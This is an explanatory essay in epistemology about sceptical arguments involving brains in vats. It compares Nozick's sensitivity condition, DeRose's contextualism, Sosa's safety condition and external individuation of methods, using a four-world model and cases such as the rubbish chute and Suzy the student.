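DeRose wanted to keep Nozick's insight that insensitive beliefs tend not to look like knowledge, without accepting abominable conjunctions. In the four-world model, Nozick tests "I have hands" at distance 2 and "I am not envatted" at distance 9. DeRose tests all your beliefs out to the same distance, which depends on the conversation. To count as knowledge, a belief must match the facts in every world within that distance.

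| Radius | Worlds inside it | "I have hands" | "I am not envatted" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A, C, B | Matches the facts in all three, so you know it | Matches the facts in all three, so you know it |
| 9 | A, C, B, V | Wrong in V, so you do not know it | Wrong in V, so you do not know it |

At radius 3, you know both that you have hands and that you are not a brain in a vat, and at radius 9 you know neither. Closure holds at each radius, and the abominable conjunction is false at both. It seems true only if you judge your belief about hands by the smaller radius and your belief about the vat by the larger one.

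The radius changes according to a conversational rule that DeRose calls the Rule of Sensitivity. When someone says that you know, or do not know, a proposition, the standards tend to rise until your belief in it would have to be sensitive to count as knowledge. If the proposition is that you have hands, the radius has to reach B, which is already inside it. If the sceptic says, "You don't know that you're not a brain in a vat", the radius has to reach V, where your belief about the vat fails and so does your belief about your hands. This explains why the sceptic's first premise seems right as soon as someone states it, and why ordinary knowledge claims seem right the rest of the time. *S Knows That P (2014)* attributes a similar view to Mark Heller, and contrasts it with the views of Stewart Cohen and David Lewis, on which the standards of evidence shift instead.

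One of Black's two objections is that contextualists have no agreed account of how a sceptic raises the standards. On DeRose's rule, saying that you do not know tends to be enough. But people often resist a sceptic successfully, so other contextualists say that the listeners must cooperate. Black answers that even perfectly cooperative listeners might not notice that the sceptic was trying to raise the standards. Cohen refers to a complicated interaction between the intentions, expectations and presuppositions of everyone in the conversation, but Black finds this too vague to show that the standards ever shift. DeRose replied in correspondence that the conditions are hard to specify, but that this is no reason to reject the view. That seems fair, since people also shift the standards for words such as "tall" and "flat" without being able to say exactly what shifts them.

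Black's other objection is that contextualism concedes too much to the sceptic. In a conversation where the radius is 9, the sceptic is right that you do not know you have hands. DeRose can reply that you still spoke truly at breakfast, when the radius was 3. But people who worry about scepticism usually start worrying while discussing it, and contextualism implies that the sceptic is right in that discussion.

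### Repairing the principle

A defender of tracking who wants to avoid both contextualism and Kripke's result can look for a weaker closure principle. Baumann finds one in *Philosophical Explanations* itself, which other writers have rarely discussed. Simplified a little, it says that you know q if you know p, competently infer q from p and so come to believe q, and two further conditions hold:

1. If q were false, you would not believe p.
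2. If q were true, you would believe p.

The added conditions require your belief in the *premise* to track the truth of the *conclusion*. In the model, they block the inference from having hands to not being envatted, because in V you would still believe that you had hands. The inference from "red barn" to "barn" meets the first condition, because if there were no barn in front of you, there would be a fake of another colour, and you would not believe that it was a red barn. It may not meet the second, because a real barn there might easily have been white. Baumann discusses a similar example, in which someone who knows that he was born in San Diego infers that he was born in the USA. He could easily have been born in San Francisco, and then he would not have believed the premise. Baumann replies that a closure principle gives only sufficient conditions for knowledge, so failing to meet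 them does not show that you lack knowledge.

The restricted principle can conflict with Nozick's four conditions. Suppose you know that your friend Hans has an animal that barks, and you infer that he has a dog. If he did not have a dog, he would have a silent wolf, and you would take it for a silent dog, so your belief that he has a dog is insensitive unless a suitable choice of method makes it sensitive. But the restricted principle implies that you know he has a dog, because you would not have believed that a silent wolf barked. Baumann thinks we should side with the principle.

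It is debatable whether this still counts as closure. Alspector-Kelly points out that everyone accepts some restricted version, so the difference between denying closure and refining it is one of degree. Nozick's version differs greatly from the original idea that knowing the premise and reasoning well were enough to know the conclusion.

Sherrilyn Roush's 2005 proposal instead changes the account of knowledge, so that you can know something either by tracking the truth or by competently inferring it from something else you know. You can then know that you are looking at a barn by deducing it from "that is a red barn", as long as you know the premise. But you can also deduce from having hands that you are not envatted. If your belief that you have hands tracks the truth, you know that you are not envatted, even though your belief that you aren't is still insensitive. This removes Nozick's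 concession to the sceptic, along with his explanation of why it seemed right. Baumann adds that this is no longer a pure tracking account.

A more common response is to replace sensitivity with safety, partly because safety seems to preserve closure. In *Sensitivity, Safety, and Epistemic Closure*, Zhao argues that the two conditions are on a par once we consider how a belief is formed. In his example, you see a dachshund. If it had not been there, a wolf would have been, and you would have mistaken the wolf for a dog. You still know that the dachshund is a dog, because a wolf looks different and you would have formed the mistaken belief by a different visual method. You then infer that the animal is not a wolf.

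Whether you know this depends on how we describe the inference. If your method is inferring from the *belief* that the animal is a dog, you would have used the same method with the wolf in front of you, and your conclusion would have been false. The conclusion is therefore insensitive, and also unsafe, because the wolf could easily have been there. If your method is inferring from the *knowledge* that the animal is a dog, you could not have used it on the wolf, so the conclusion passes both tests. Zhao does not say which description is correct. The second secures closure too easily, since no conclusion that you validly infer from knowledge could be false. It would also allow you to know that you are not a brain in a vat, because such a brain does not know that it has hands and so could not use the same method.

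### A reason or a price

Alspector-Kelly shows why it is difficult for defenders of Nozick to accept a few closure failures about vats and disguised mules and keep the principle everywhere else. From "I have hands" you can infer "I have hands or I am not envatted". Since having hands rules out being a handless brain in a vat, that sentence is true in exactly the same worlds as "I am not envatted". So if you always keep knowledge when you add an "or" and when you exchange a proposition for a logically equivalent one, you can get from knowing that you have hands to knowing that you are not envatted. Nozick accepted both steps, so his position as he wrote it is inconsistent. In the model, the "or" sentence is false only in V, where you would still believe it, so his own conditions require him to give up the step that adds an "or". He would then have to say that you can know you have hands without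 knowing that you either have hands or are not envatted.

A defender can reply that it is just as intuitive that you cannot learn that you are not envatted from the fact that you have hands, by any chain of steps. That is a reason to doubt that the chain gives you new knowledge, but one can accept that doubt and keep closure by distinguishing closure from transmission. Lottery cases offer more independent support for denying closure, since they are intuitive even to people who reject the tracking account. In Baumann's example, you know you will never own 50 million dollars. This entails that you will never win that much in a lottery, but if you hold a ticket, you do not seem to know that. One can still keep closure by saying either that you do not know what you will own or that you do know your ticket will lose.

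Dretske saw that someone already sure that scepticism is wrong will be tempted to reject closure for that reason. He said that this hardly amounts to an argument against scepticism, which would need independent grounds for rejecting closure. The grounds he gave were an analogy that he thought weak, and the sensitivity account does not supply better ones, since the red barn case gives us reason to doubt what it implies about deduction. Rejecting closure is therefore a drawback of the way Nozick and Dretske preserve everyday knowledge, and they give a sceptic who finds closure obvious little reason to abandon it.

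## The rubbish bag in the chute: from sensitivity to safety

You drop a bag of rubbish down the chute of your high-rise building and go out. A few minutes later, you believe that the bag is in the basement. You are right, and most people would say that you know it is there. But if the bag had snagged on the way down, you would still believe that it was in the basement, so your belief is insensitive. The case comes from Ernest Sosa's *How to Defeat Opposition to Moore* (1999). Like Vogel's case of the melted ice, it suggests that knowledge does not require sensitivity. Sosa proposed replacing sensitivity with a condition that would allow you to know you are not a brain in a vat.

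### Turning the conditional round

The sensitivity condition is "If p were false, you would not believe p." Sosa swapped the two halves and dropped the negations to get his first statement of safety, "If you believed p, p would be true." The two are contrapositives, and in mathematics a conditional and its contrapositive are always both true or both false. For example, if every square is a rectangle, then anything that is not a rectangle is not a square.

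"Would" conditionals do not obey this rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* gives an example from David Lewis. Boris wanted to go to a party but stayed away, solely to avoid Olga. Olga went, and would have been even more willing to go if Boris had been there. So if Boris had gone, Olga would still have gone. But it is false that if Olga had not gone, Boris would still have stayed away, since she was his only reason for doing so. We test the first conditional in the closest world where Boris goes, and the second in a different world, the closest one where Olga does not. Similarly, a test for sensitivity starts from worlds where p is false, while a test for safety starts from worlds where you believe p.

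On the usual closest-world theory, every true belief would automatically pass Sosa's test, just as it would pass Nozick's fourth condition. Zalabardo (2017) explains in *Safety, sensitivity and differential support* that if you believe p, the closest world in which you believe p is the actual one. But a belief can be true by luck, as in Bertrand Russell's example of the stopped clock. You look at a clock that shows noon, and it is noon, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. You are right, yet you could easily have looked a minute later and been wrong. To catch cases like this, Sosa widened the test, as Nozick had done, and required p to be true in every world where you believe it within a fixed distance of the actual one.

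A belief can be safe even if you could easily have missed the truth, as long as you could not easily have held it falsely. Danilo Šuster, in the Croatian Journal of Philosophy (2015), quotes an example of Sosa's in which a large pelican lands on your lawn in plain view, and you know that there is a bird in the garden. The only bird there might easily have been a small robin hidden in its nest, and you would have had no idea it was there. But that possibility does not seem to affect what you know when you see the pelican.

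### Safety on the four worlds

In the four-world model, "close" means within distance 3. Here is how your two beliefs do:

| World | Distance | "I have hands" | "I am not envatted" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | You believe it, and it is true | You believe it, and it is true |
| C | 1 | You believe it, and it is true | You believe it, and it is true |
| B | 2 | You do not believe it, so B does not count | You believe it, and it is true |
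| V | 9 | You believe it falsely, but V is too remote to count | You believe it falsely, but V is too remote to count |

Both beliefs are safe, so a neo-Moorean can keep closure and reject the sceptic's first premise, that you do not know you are not a brain in a vat. DeRose's view gives the same verdicts until the sceptic mentions vats, whereas on Sosa's view the range of relevant worlds stays fixed whatever anyone says.

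Safety seems to preserve closure in general as well. Suppose your belief that p is safe and you deduce q from it. In any close world where you reach p in the same way and deduce q from it, p is true, so q is true too. This argument covers only worlds where you reach q by that deduction, so the result depends on how we describe your method, as with Zhao's dachshund and wolf.

Safety is also only one condition on knowledge. Zalabardo notes that replacing sensitivity with safety removes one line of support for the sceptic's first premise. It does not follow that you know you are not envatted, because you may lack something else that knowledge requires. The reply also assumes that V is remote, and critics have asked whether a neo-Moorean is entitled to assume that.

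The rubbish bag is a harder case for safety than it looks. Sosa took worlds in which the bag snags to be remote because snags are rare. Wallace, in *A Defence of the Sensitivity Analysis of Knowledge*, objects that an unlikely event can happen in a close world. In a fair raffle among about 500,000 friends, something very unlikely happens whoever wins. If unlikely events happened only in remote worlds, every world containing the raffle would be remote. A world in which the bag snags may differ from ours only in where the bag is and in the exact shape of the chute. If such worlds are close, your belief about the bag is unsafe, and Sosa cannot use the example to favour safety over sensitivity.

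Wallace goes further and denies that you know where the bag is. He compares you to a worker at a nuclear plant who presses a button to send safety rods down a chute. The rods very rarely snag, and this time they arrive. Wallace thinks it would be wrong to say that the worker knew the danger was over. Many people will agree, but perhaps only because thousands of lives depend on the rods and the worker ought to check. Wallace answers that Sosa can't explain the difference between the two cases this way, because Sosa rejects the idea that standards for knowledge shift with the context. But one can think that the worker should check without denying that the worker knows. The example therefore gives little reason to change one's mind about an ordinary bag of rubbish, though it is still an open question how close the worlds are in which the bag snags.

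### Why the sceptic's premise seems true

A neo-Moorean who claims to know that no one has envatted us has to explain why so many people think we don't know this. According to Sosa, these people confuse safety with sensitivity. They notice that we would believe we were not envatted even if we were, and conclude that we do not know. That would be right if knowledge required sensitivity, but Sosa holds that it requires safety. He thinks people easily mistake one requirement for the other because they tend to assume that a "would" conditional and its contrapositive are equivalent.

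This explanation accounts for the vat case, but the same confusion should also affect other cases. Your belief about the rubbish bag is insensitive, yet people readily say that you know where the bag is, and Sosa's argument against sensitivity relies on their saying so. The belief about the intelligent dog is a problem for Sosa's explanation, just as it was for Nozick's. Sosa needs a further difference between these cases and the vat case to explain why people are confused only about the vat.

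### Stricter and looser versions

Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard have also defended safety, in different forms. Williamson holds that if you know something, you could not easily have been wrong in a similar case. Similar cases include those where you believe a slightly different proposition on a slightly different basis. He thinks that whether a case counts as similar depends partly on whether we would attribute knowledge, so he does not offer safety as a test you could apply without already having views about who knows what. On his version, you could not first establish that the vat scenario is remote and then use that to prove that you know you are not in a vat.

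Pritchard starts from the idea of luck. If a sniper's bullet misses you by a metre, you are lucky. If it misses by a centimetre, you are luckier, because the world in which it hits you is closer. He applies this to beliefs, counting a belief as safe if it is true in *all* the very close worlds, and *most* of the other nearby ones, where you form it in the same way. Sosa and Williamson allow no mistakes in any close world. This difference does not affect the reply to the sceptic, because all three treat vat worlds as too remote to count.

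Even Pritchard's version may be too strict. Baumann, in the same issue of the Croatian Journal of Philosophy, describes Jack, who finishes his first letter to his old friend Jill at five past midnight on 1 January 2001. Jack knows the date, and he believes it took him until the twenty-first century to write to her. He is right, but he wrongly thinks the century began a year earlier. If he had finished six minutes sooner, he would have believed the same thing and been wrong. That possibility seems very close, so his belief seems unsafe. But if Jack's confusion stopped him from knowing which century he was in, many people did not know it either in early 2001. A safety theorist could reply that Jack doesn't know, or that the earlier finish is not a close possibility, but Baumann finds neither reply convincing.

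### Beliefs that pass too easily

A more common complaint is that safety is too weak a condition. If p is true in every close world, then you don't believe it falsely in any of them, however you came to believe it. Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide whether to believe that she is a brain in a vat, and as a result believes that she is not. On Sosa's simple definition, her belief is safe. Topey, in *Saving Sensitivity*, makes the general point that a belief can be safe without responding to the facts at all.

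Šuster borrows the terms "near-safe" and "far-safe" from Alspector-Kelly. Your belief that you have hands is near-safe because in B, a close world where you lack hands, you do not believe that you have them. Your belief that you are not envatted is far-safe because it isn't false in any close world. The first belief is safe partly because of what you can see, whereas the second is safe because V is remote, regardless of what you can see. Dretske and Mark Heller objected to counting far-safe beliefs as knowledge when the believer cannot rule out any of the worlds in which they are false.

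Mathematics provides the clearest examples, since a mathematical truth is true in every possible world. Wallace imagines that Fermat believed his last theorem out of vanity, because he believed every conjecture that bore his name. Šuster describes a case of Nenad Miščević's in which a woman makes two mistakes in a proof that happen to cancel out, so she reaches a true conclusion. Neither person seems to know that their theorem is true, although their belief in it could not have been false.

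Pritchard and Williamson can deal with these cases by considering other beliefs the same method might have produced. If the woman had made only one of her mistakes, she would probably have reached a false conclusion. Fermat's vanity could have led him to believe a false conjecture, and the coin could have landed the other way. So the simple form of the complaint shows only that a safety test should cover more than a single proposition.

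Zalabardo gives a case that is harder to handle. Roger has misunderstood Putnam's thought experiment, so he thinks that people envat brains all the time. But he is sure that MI6, the British intelligence service, keeps no envatted brains, because a friend who works there told him so. The friend is a cleaner who has no access to secrets and makes up answers to humour him. Roger's belief is true, but it isn't knowledge.

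If your belief is safe because vat worlds are too remote to count against it, Roger's belief is safe too. A world in which MI6 keeps brains in vats is as remote as one in which your own brain is in a vat, since both require someone to have envatted a brain. But Roger's belief is insensitive, because in some of the closest worlds where MI6 does keep such brains, the friend would still tell him that it does not.

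Roger may fail the broader safety test, since a friend who invents answers could easily tell him something false on another subject. Zalabardo therefore changes the story. The friend is now reliable about everything else, but wrongly believes that MI6 keeps envatted brains and is determined to hide this from Roger. He tells Roger that MI6 keeps none, which he means as a lie but which happens to be true. He would say the same in every close world, and his other answers are reliable, so Roger could not easily have formed a false belief by trusting him. Yet it still seems wrong to say that Roger knows that MI6 keeps no envatted brains.

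Roger's case gives a reason to prefer sensitivity to safety, which Sosa had claimed no one could find. Zalabardo does not conclude that knowledge requires sensitivity, because that requirement may give wrong results in other cases. Nor does Zalabardo conclude that Sosa's whole account fails, because Sosa can add further conditions. The case shows that you and Roger both have safe beliefs about vats, but Roger's is not knowledge. To answer the sceptic, a neo-Moorean therefore has to identify something other than the remoteness of vats that you have and Roger lacks.

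### What enquirers want

In *Beware of Safety*, Piller (2019) argues that people who want the truth have no reason to want their beliefs to be safe. Suppose you wake up on your wedding day, look at your watch and see that it is ten to nine. The wedding starts at nine. You badly want to know the time, so you shout to a passer-by, who confirms it. But you certainly don't want your belief to be true, and you don't want it to be true in other close worlds either.

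Piller compares wanting the truth to wanting comfortable shoes. You want shoes that fit your feet, and likewise you want beliefs that fit the world, whatever the world is like. Safety starts from a particular belief and requires the world to fit it across a range of situations. Piller thinks this is backwards, like wanting feet that fit a particular pair of shoes.

This does not clearly count against safety as a condition on knowledge. You do not want it to be ten to nine, but you cannot know that it is ten to nine unless it is true. So a condition can be necessary for knowledge even if you would rather a particular belief did not meet it. Piller replies that you want to know what time it is, which is different from wanting the belief that it is ten to nine to be knowledge. That seems right as an account of what you want, but it leaves open whether the belief you end up with must be safe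 to be knowledge.

Piller also imagines a brother who notices an insult only when someone shouts obscenities in his face. Whenever he believes someone has insulted him, he is right and could not easily have been wrong, so these beliefs are safe. But he often mistakes subtler insults for harmless remarks. Piller concludes that we should care about whether a *person* is safe from error, and that people achieve this by being sensitive to the relevant distinctions. A safety theorist can accept that the brother is a poor judge of insults and still say that he knows when someone has shouted one at him, just as you know about the pelican even if you would have missed the robin.

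None of this helps the sceptic much. Piller allows that a person can be reasonably sensitive to whether a sceptical scenario holds if she gets it right in all the close worlds, even though she would get it wrong in a remote one. This version of sensitivity is weaker than Nozick's, and it lets us dismiss the vat scenario for the same reason Sosa does, namely that it is remote.

### One range of worlds for both tests

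Šuster and Zalabardo both think philosophers have compared safety and sensitivity unfairly, because the safety test covers a whole range of worlds while the sensitivity test covers only the closest ones where the belief is false. In Zalabardo's example of how this can go wrong, you are looking at a vase on a stand, and a hidden projector will produce a perfect hologram of the vase if someone removes it while the room is at 19°C or above. The room is at 18°C. If the vase were not there, the room would still be at 18°C and you would see an empty stand, so your belief that there is a vase is sensitive. But the room could easily have been a degree warmer, and then you could have been looking at a hologram, so your belief is unsafe.

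Zalabardo's solution is to widen the sensitivity test so that it extends as far beyond the closest world in which p is false as the safety test extends beyond the actual world. Suppose the closest world without the vase is at distance 1, the closest world with the hologram is at distance 2, and the safety test covers distances up to 3. The sensitivity test now covers distances up to 1 + 3 = 4, so it includes the hologram world and the belief fails both tests. On this definition, every sensitive belief is also safe, because the sensitivity test always reaches at least as far as the safety test.

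Šuster instead restricts the sensitivity test to close worlds, which makes it equivalent to safety. Safety requires that p be true in every close world where you believe it, and restricted sensitivity requires that you not believe p in any close world where it is false. Both conditions therefore rule out the same close worlds, those in which you believe p and p is false.

The two proposals agree about the vase but disagree about the vat:

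| Test | Worlds it covers | "I have hands" | "I am not envatted" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Worlds up to 3 where you hold the belief | Passes | Passes |
| Sensitivity, Zalabardo | Worlds where the belief is false, up to 3 beyond the closest | Passes (up to 5) | Fails (up to 12) |
| Sensitivity, Šuster | Worlds where the belief is false, up to 3 | Passes | Passes, as there are none |

If Šuster is right, Sosa's diagnosis is wrong, since people cannot go wrong by confusing two equivalent conditions. Šuster also questions the examples meant to show that "would" conditionals have no valid contrapositives. He observes that they tend to involve "even if" or "still", as in "Even if Boris had gone, Olga would still have gone", which indicates that the first thing makes no difference to the second. He thinks that conditionals expressing a real connection do have valid contrapositives. For example,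 if the farmer would not irrigate his field in heavy rain, and he irrigated it at noon, you can conclude that it was not raining heavily then.

A follower of Nozick can reply that Šuster has removed the point of sensitivity, which was to ask what you would believe if p were false, however strange the circumstances needed to make it false. If we no longer ask this, "I am not envatted" passes by default. The choice between Šuster and Zalabardo therefore depends on whether a remote possibility can matter to a belief that is false only in remote possibilities, which Nozick and the neo-Mooreans already disagree about.

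Šuster accepts that passing by default does not explain how you know anything. He hopes there is more to your belief that you are not envatted, and compares it to the freezing of water. At ordinary pressures water freezes at about 0°C, and only an enormous change in pressure would make much difference. The connection between cooling water and its freezing is real, even though it would break down in extreme conditions. Perhaps your belief is also connected to your surroundings in a way that would break down only in something like a vat.

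### Adding an ability

Many safety theorists now say that Roger lacks an ability. Sosa himself came to hold that knowledge is "apt" belief, meaning belief that is true because of the believer's competence, as an archer's shot may hit the target because of her skill. Pritchard kept safety and also required that a true belief be due to the believer's cognitive ability. Christoph Kelp's "safe-apt" view, set out in *Knowledge*, also combines safety with a condition on competence.

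Pritchard makes the addition because of a case that Piller discusses. A man called Temp takes readings from a broken thermometer that fluctuates at random. Each time he looks at it, someone instantly adjusts the temperature of the room to match the reading. Temp's beliefs are always true, and Pritchard thinks they are both safe and sensitive. He denies that Temp knows the temperature, because the other person's work makes the beliefs true, not Temp's ability. Piller replies that Temp would know the temperature if he understood the arrangement. Pritchard can agree, because Temp would then be using his understanding of it.

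An ability condition deals with the case of Roger, whose belief is true only because a friend who meant to deceive him got his own facts wrong. But it also changes the neo-Moorean reply to the sceptic. Sosa now thinks that aptness may be enough for knowledge without safety, since a skilful shot can hit the target even if a gust of wind could easily have blown it off course. Šuster wonders whether the neo-Moorean reply still works after this change. A neo-Moorean who adopts an ability condition has to say which ability accounts for your true belief that you are not envatted. It cannot be an ability to notice when you are in a vat, because you have no such ability.

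One candidate is the ability to see your hands and infer that you are not envatted, but this is Moore's inference again, and many people doubt that you could learn this that way. Piller mentions another possibility in discussing dreams. You may be able to tell that you are awake when you are, even if you cannot tell that you are dreaming when you are. Similarly, you might be able to recognise ordinary surroundings when you are in them, even if you could not recognise a vat from the inside. You could exercise that ability only if you were not in a vat.

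## The student who was nearly envatted: what counts as the same method

In the four-world model, your method is to go by your experience, and you use that method even in V, where you are a brain in a vat. Many philosophers now deny that you and such a brain share a method. If they are right, V is irrelevant to the tests for safety and sensitivity, because both tests cover only worlds in which you form your belief by the method you actually use.

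### Why the tests mention methods

Nozick added this restriction to handle the case of a grandmother who sees that her grandson is well when he visits. If he had been ill or dead, the family would have told her he was well to spare her feelings, and she would have believed them. Without the restriction, her belief counts as insensitive, and also as unsafe if he could easily have fallen ill. Yet she has had a good look at him, so surely she knows that he is well.

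In the world where her grandson is ill, the grandmother's mistake would come from what her relatives told her, not from what she saw. Nozick therefore rewrote condition 3: if p were false and you used the same method to settle whether p, you would not believe p by that method. The grandmother meets this condition, because if her grandson were ill and she saw him, she would notice. Safety theorists make the same change, counting only the close worlds in which she goes by sight.

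Condition 4 needs the restriction too. In Black's retelling of another of Nozick's examples, Silas remembers seeing rain in London yesterday. If he had been stuck in New York, a friend would have told him, wrongly, that London had stayed dry, and he would have believed it. But he would then have been relying on his friend rather than his memory, so this possibility does not stop him knowing that it rained.

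These cases are easy because seeing something is plainly different from being told about it. It is harder to say whether you use the same method when you see your hand and when a computer gives you the experience of seeing it.

### From the inside or from the outside

Nozick thought that you use the same method in both cases. On his view, methods are the same if they give you the same experience "from the inside". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this an internal way of counting methods, because two people who are alike internally and form the same belief always use the same method. If you count methods externally, they may use different ones.

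Haicheng Zhao defends Nozick's principle in *Sensitivity, Safety, and Brains in Vats* (2023). (He is not the Zhao who discussed the dachshund and the wolf.) He points out that the principle compares particular occasions on which people form beliefs, not general kinds of process. Although vision and taking a hallucinogenic drug are different kinds of process, if you see a zebra and a drug gives someone else exactly the same experience, the principle implies that you both formed the belief "there is a zebra" by the same method.

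For Williamson and Pritchard, whether two beliefs are formed by the same method depends partly on things outside the believer. Williamson includes the causal process that led to a belief in its basis. Suppose you correctly believe that you are drinking pure water. If someone had put an undetectable toxin in the glass, you would have believed the same thing on a different basis, even though the water would have tasted the same. Similarly, Pritchard holds that you form your beliefs about your hands by perceiving them, and that a brain in a vat cannot form beliefs in that way.

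The disagreement is partly about whether you must be able to tell which method you are using. Nozick thought that a difference between methods must be one you could detect. Pritchard replies that people are often wrong about how they came to believe something. Williamson argues that there are hardly any conditions you can always detect. As you walk backwards from a desk with a pencil on it, your judgement of what is on the desk gradually turns into guesswork, and you cannot tell exactly when it stops being reliable. If looking from close up and from across the room were the same method, the mistakes you could make from across the room would count against what you know when standing at the desk.

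The pencil example gives a good reason to divide methods finely but a weaker reason to count them externally, since a pencil in front of you looks different from a distant blur. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that such arguments remove one reason for counting methods internally but do not show that doing so is wrong.

### A brain without eyes

Black combines external methods with sensitivity, and reaches the opposite conclusion from Nozick about the vat. He argues against Nozick's way of counting methods with the case of Ray, who has been blind from birth. One day Ray has an experience of purplish light and wrongly thinks he is gaining his sight. His experience may be just like yours when you see a purple light flash in a dark room, but Ray is not seeing anything. Black concludes that visual perception requires both the right kind of experience and something like light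 reaching the retina and signals passing along the optic nerve.

This example shows that Ray is not seeing, which Nozick could accept. It does not show that a test for knowledge must count Ray's method as different from yours, because the test may need to count processes as the same method even when ordinary language distinguishes them.

If Black is right about methods, he has a quick reply to the sceptic. You believe that you are not envatted either because you perceive your hands or because you infer it from other things you perceive. Both methods depend on sense organs such as retinas, eardrums and taste buds, though Black also allows for artificial eyes. A brain in a vat has no sense organs, so there is no world in which you are envatted and form the belief by either method, and so no vat world makes your belief insensitive. You know both that you have hands and that you are not envatted,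 and closure holds between the two.

Your belief may now seem to pass the test too easily. Nozick's revised condition 3 concerns what you would believe if you were envatted and using your senses, a situation Black says is impossible. On the usual theory, a "would" conditional with an impossible first half is true whatever its second half is. So "If you were envatted and using your senses, you would believe you were not envatted" is true, but so is the sentence Black needs. He replies that using your senses does not guarantee that you believe, on that basis, that you are not envatted. He is right, since you might never have thought about vats. But if you do hold the belief, it still meets condition 3 simply because the conditional's first half is impossible.

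Black also has to explain why you seem not to know that you are not envatted. He distinguishes sceptical hypotheses that are merely persuasive from those that are "epistemically potent". A persuasive hypothesis explains how you might come to believe something false, while a potent one explains how you might do so *by the methods you actually use*. Suppose a sceptic suggests that you are a large bat whose sonar often leads it to believe, wrongly, that there is a book on the desk. This explains how you might be wrong about the book, but you are using sight, not sonar, so the suggestion does not threaten what you know. Black thinks the vat hypothesis is no more potent than this one. People take it more seriously because a brain in a vat would have experiences like ours, so they assume it would also use our methods.

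Black admits that his reply may not work against every sceptical scenario, since in some of them you might use your actual methods. A sceptic could imagine that your whole body is in the tank and your eyes work, but someone controls all the light that reaches them. Black would then need some other reason to say that you were not using sight. He suggests that further facts about our methods might supply one, but only hints at what they are.

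### Where the method belongs in the sentence

Black later stated the sensitivity condition differently: if p were false, you would not believe p *by the method you actually use*. The method now appears only in the second half, so the "if" part no longer describes anything impossible. In V, you believe that you are not envatted, but you do not believe it by perception, so your actual belief is sensitive.

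Bin Zhao (2025), in *On Mentioning Belief-Formation Methods in Sensitivity Subjunctives*, argues that moving the method solves one problem but creates another. He changes the grandmother's case so that her eyesight is too poor to tell a healthy person from a sick one. She looks at her grandson and correctly believes he is well. If he were ill, her relatives would again tell her he was well. She does not know that he is well, because she is right only by luck. But on Black's later version her belief is sensitive, because if her grandson were ill, she would be relying on her relatives' word, not her sight.

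If the grandmother lived alone, she would have to rely on her eyes when her grandson was ill, so her belief would be insensitive. Bin Zhao finds it implausible that the relatives make this difference. In both cases she lacks knowledge because her eyesight is poor.

Nozick's version, with the method in the "if" part, gets both of these cases right, because it depends on what she would believe if she looked at her grandson when he was ill. But it gets the rubbish bag wrong. Your method includes having seen the bag go down the chute, so we consider only worlds in which it snagged on the way. On Black's later version, we look for the closest world in which the bag is not in the basement, whatever your method there. Perhaps you were busy and never took the rubbish out, or the chute was closed for maintenance. In those worlds you do not believe the bag is in the basement, so your belief is sensitive.

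| Case | Does the person seem to know? | Method in the "if" part | Method in the "would" part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmother with good sight | Yes | Passes | Passes |
| Grandmother with poor sight, relatives ready to lie | No | Fails | Passes |
| Grandmother with poor sight, alone | No | Fails | Fails |
| Rubbish bag in the chute | Yes | Fails | Passes |

Neither version gets all four cases right. A defender of Nozick's version could say, as Becker and Roush do, that you know only that the bag is *very likely* to be in the basement. Bin Zhao replies that we don't talk about such knowledge this way, since we say we know the sun will rise tomorrow, not just that it very likely will. Discussing the other version, he considers the possibility that the bag could easily have snagged even in a reliable chute. He thinks that we would then hesitate to say you know where it is, just as we hesitate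 to say you know your lottery ticket will lose.

The case of the grandmother with poor sight is also a problem for Black's reply to the sceptic. Her belief passes his later test only because she would have stopped using her eyes, not because her eyes would have shown her that her grandson was ill. Your belief that you are not envatted passes for the same reason. Black could answer that her eyes might mislead her about her grandson, whereas yours could never mislead you about being in a vat, because you could not use them there. But this answer depends on what would happen if you used the *same* method, so it puts the method back in the "if" part of the condition and makes the condition true by default.

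### Suzy's narrow escape

Haicheng Zhao's main argument against external methods uses a story about a student called Suzy. In her world, scientists have secretly built everything they need to keep brains in vats, and a criminal gang kidnaps people for them. The scientists erase each victim's memory of the kidnapping, and life seems to the victim to go on as before. The police don't know what has happened to the missing people. Recently the gang has become interested in college students in Suzy's area.

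Suzy has never heard of any of this. She learns in a philosophy class that she could conceivably be a brain in a vat, and like most people she believes she is not one. She is right, but the gang is kidnapping many of her fellow students at that moment and could easily have taken her.

It seems that Suzy does not know she is not envatted. Those who think that none of us knows we are not envatted should say the same about Suzy. A neo-Moorean who thinks that you know it because envatment is a remote possibility for you should also agree, since it is not remote for Suzy. Black has less reason to agree, because his explanation of how you know does not appeal to remoteness. Zhao's argument against him relies mainly on the judgement that someone in Suzy's position does not know she is not envatted.

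We can represent Suzy's situation in the model by keeping A as the actual world and moving V from distance 9 to distance 1. In V she has only recently been envatted, so her words still have their ordinary meanings. The table shows the results for your belief "I am not envatted" and for Suzy's.

| Test | You, with V at 9 | Suzy, with V at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, internal methods | Passes | Fails |
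| Sensitivity, internal methods | Fails | Fails |
| Safety, external methods | Passes | Passes |
| Sensitivity, external methods | Passes | Passes |

If methods are individuated internally, Suzy uses the same method in V, so her belief is both unsafe and insensitive. If they are individuated externally, her method in V is different, because there she would not be using her senses. Her belief is then safe, since she does not hold it falsely by the same method in any close world. It is also sensitive by default, since she could not be envatted and use that method. On the external view, then, her belief is as safe and sensitive as yours, even though the gang might be at her door.

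The same problem arises in cases without vats. Suppose a poisoner has put an undetectable toxin in every glass on the table except yours. You believe your water is pure, and it is, but it seems you do not know this. If drinking poisoned water gives you a different basis for the belief, the worlds in which you picked up another glass do not count, so your belief is safe.

One could say that Suzy meets the safety and sensitivity conditions but fails some other condition on knowledge. Haicheng Zhao replies that her belief is defective because it could so easily have been false, which is what a tracking condition is supposed to detect. We can also fill in the story so that she meets every other condition you meet. For example, Kelp has suggested that people can recognise that nobody could easily have envatted them. Suzy, like you, might form her belief in this way without being able to say how.

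A defender of Kelp could object that you can recognise only what is true, so Suzy cannot recognise that nobody could easily have envatted her, because somebody could. Zhao answers that we also use "recognise" for mistakes, as when someone says "I recognised him as Tom, but it was his twin". Even if the defender is right about the word, the ability would distinguish you from Suzy only because envatment is a remote possibility for you.

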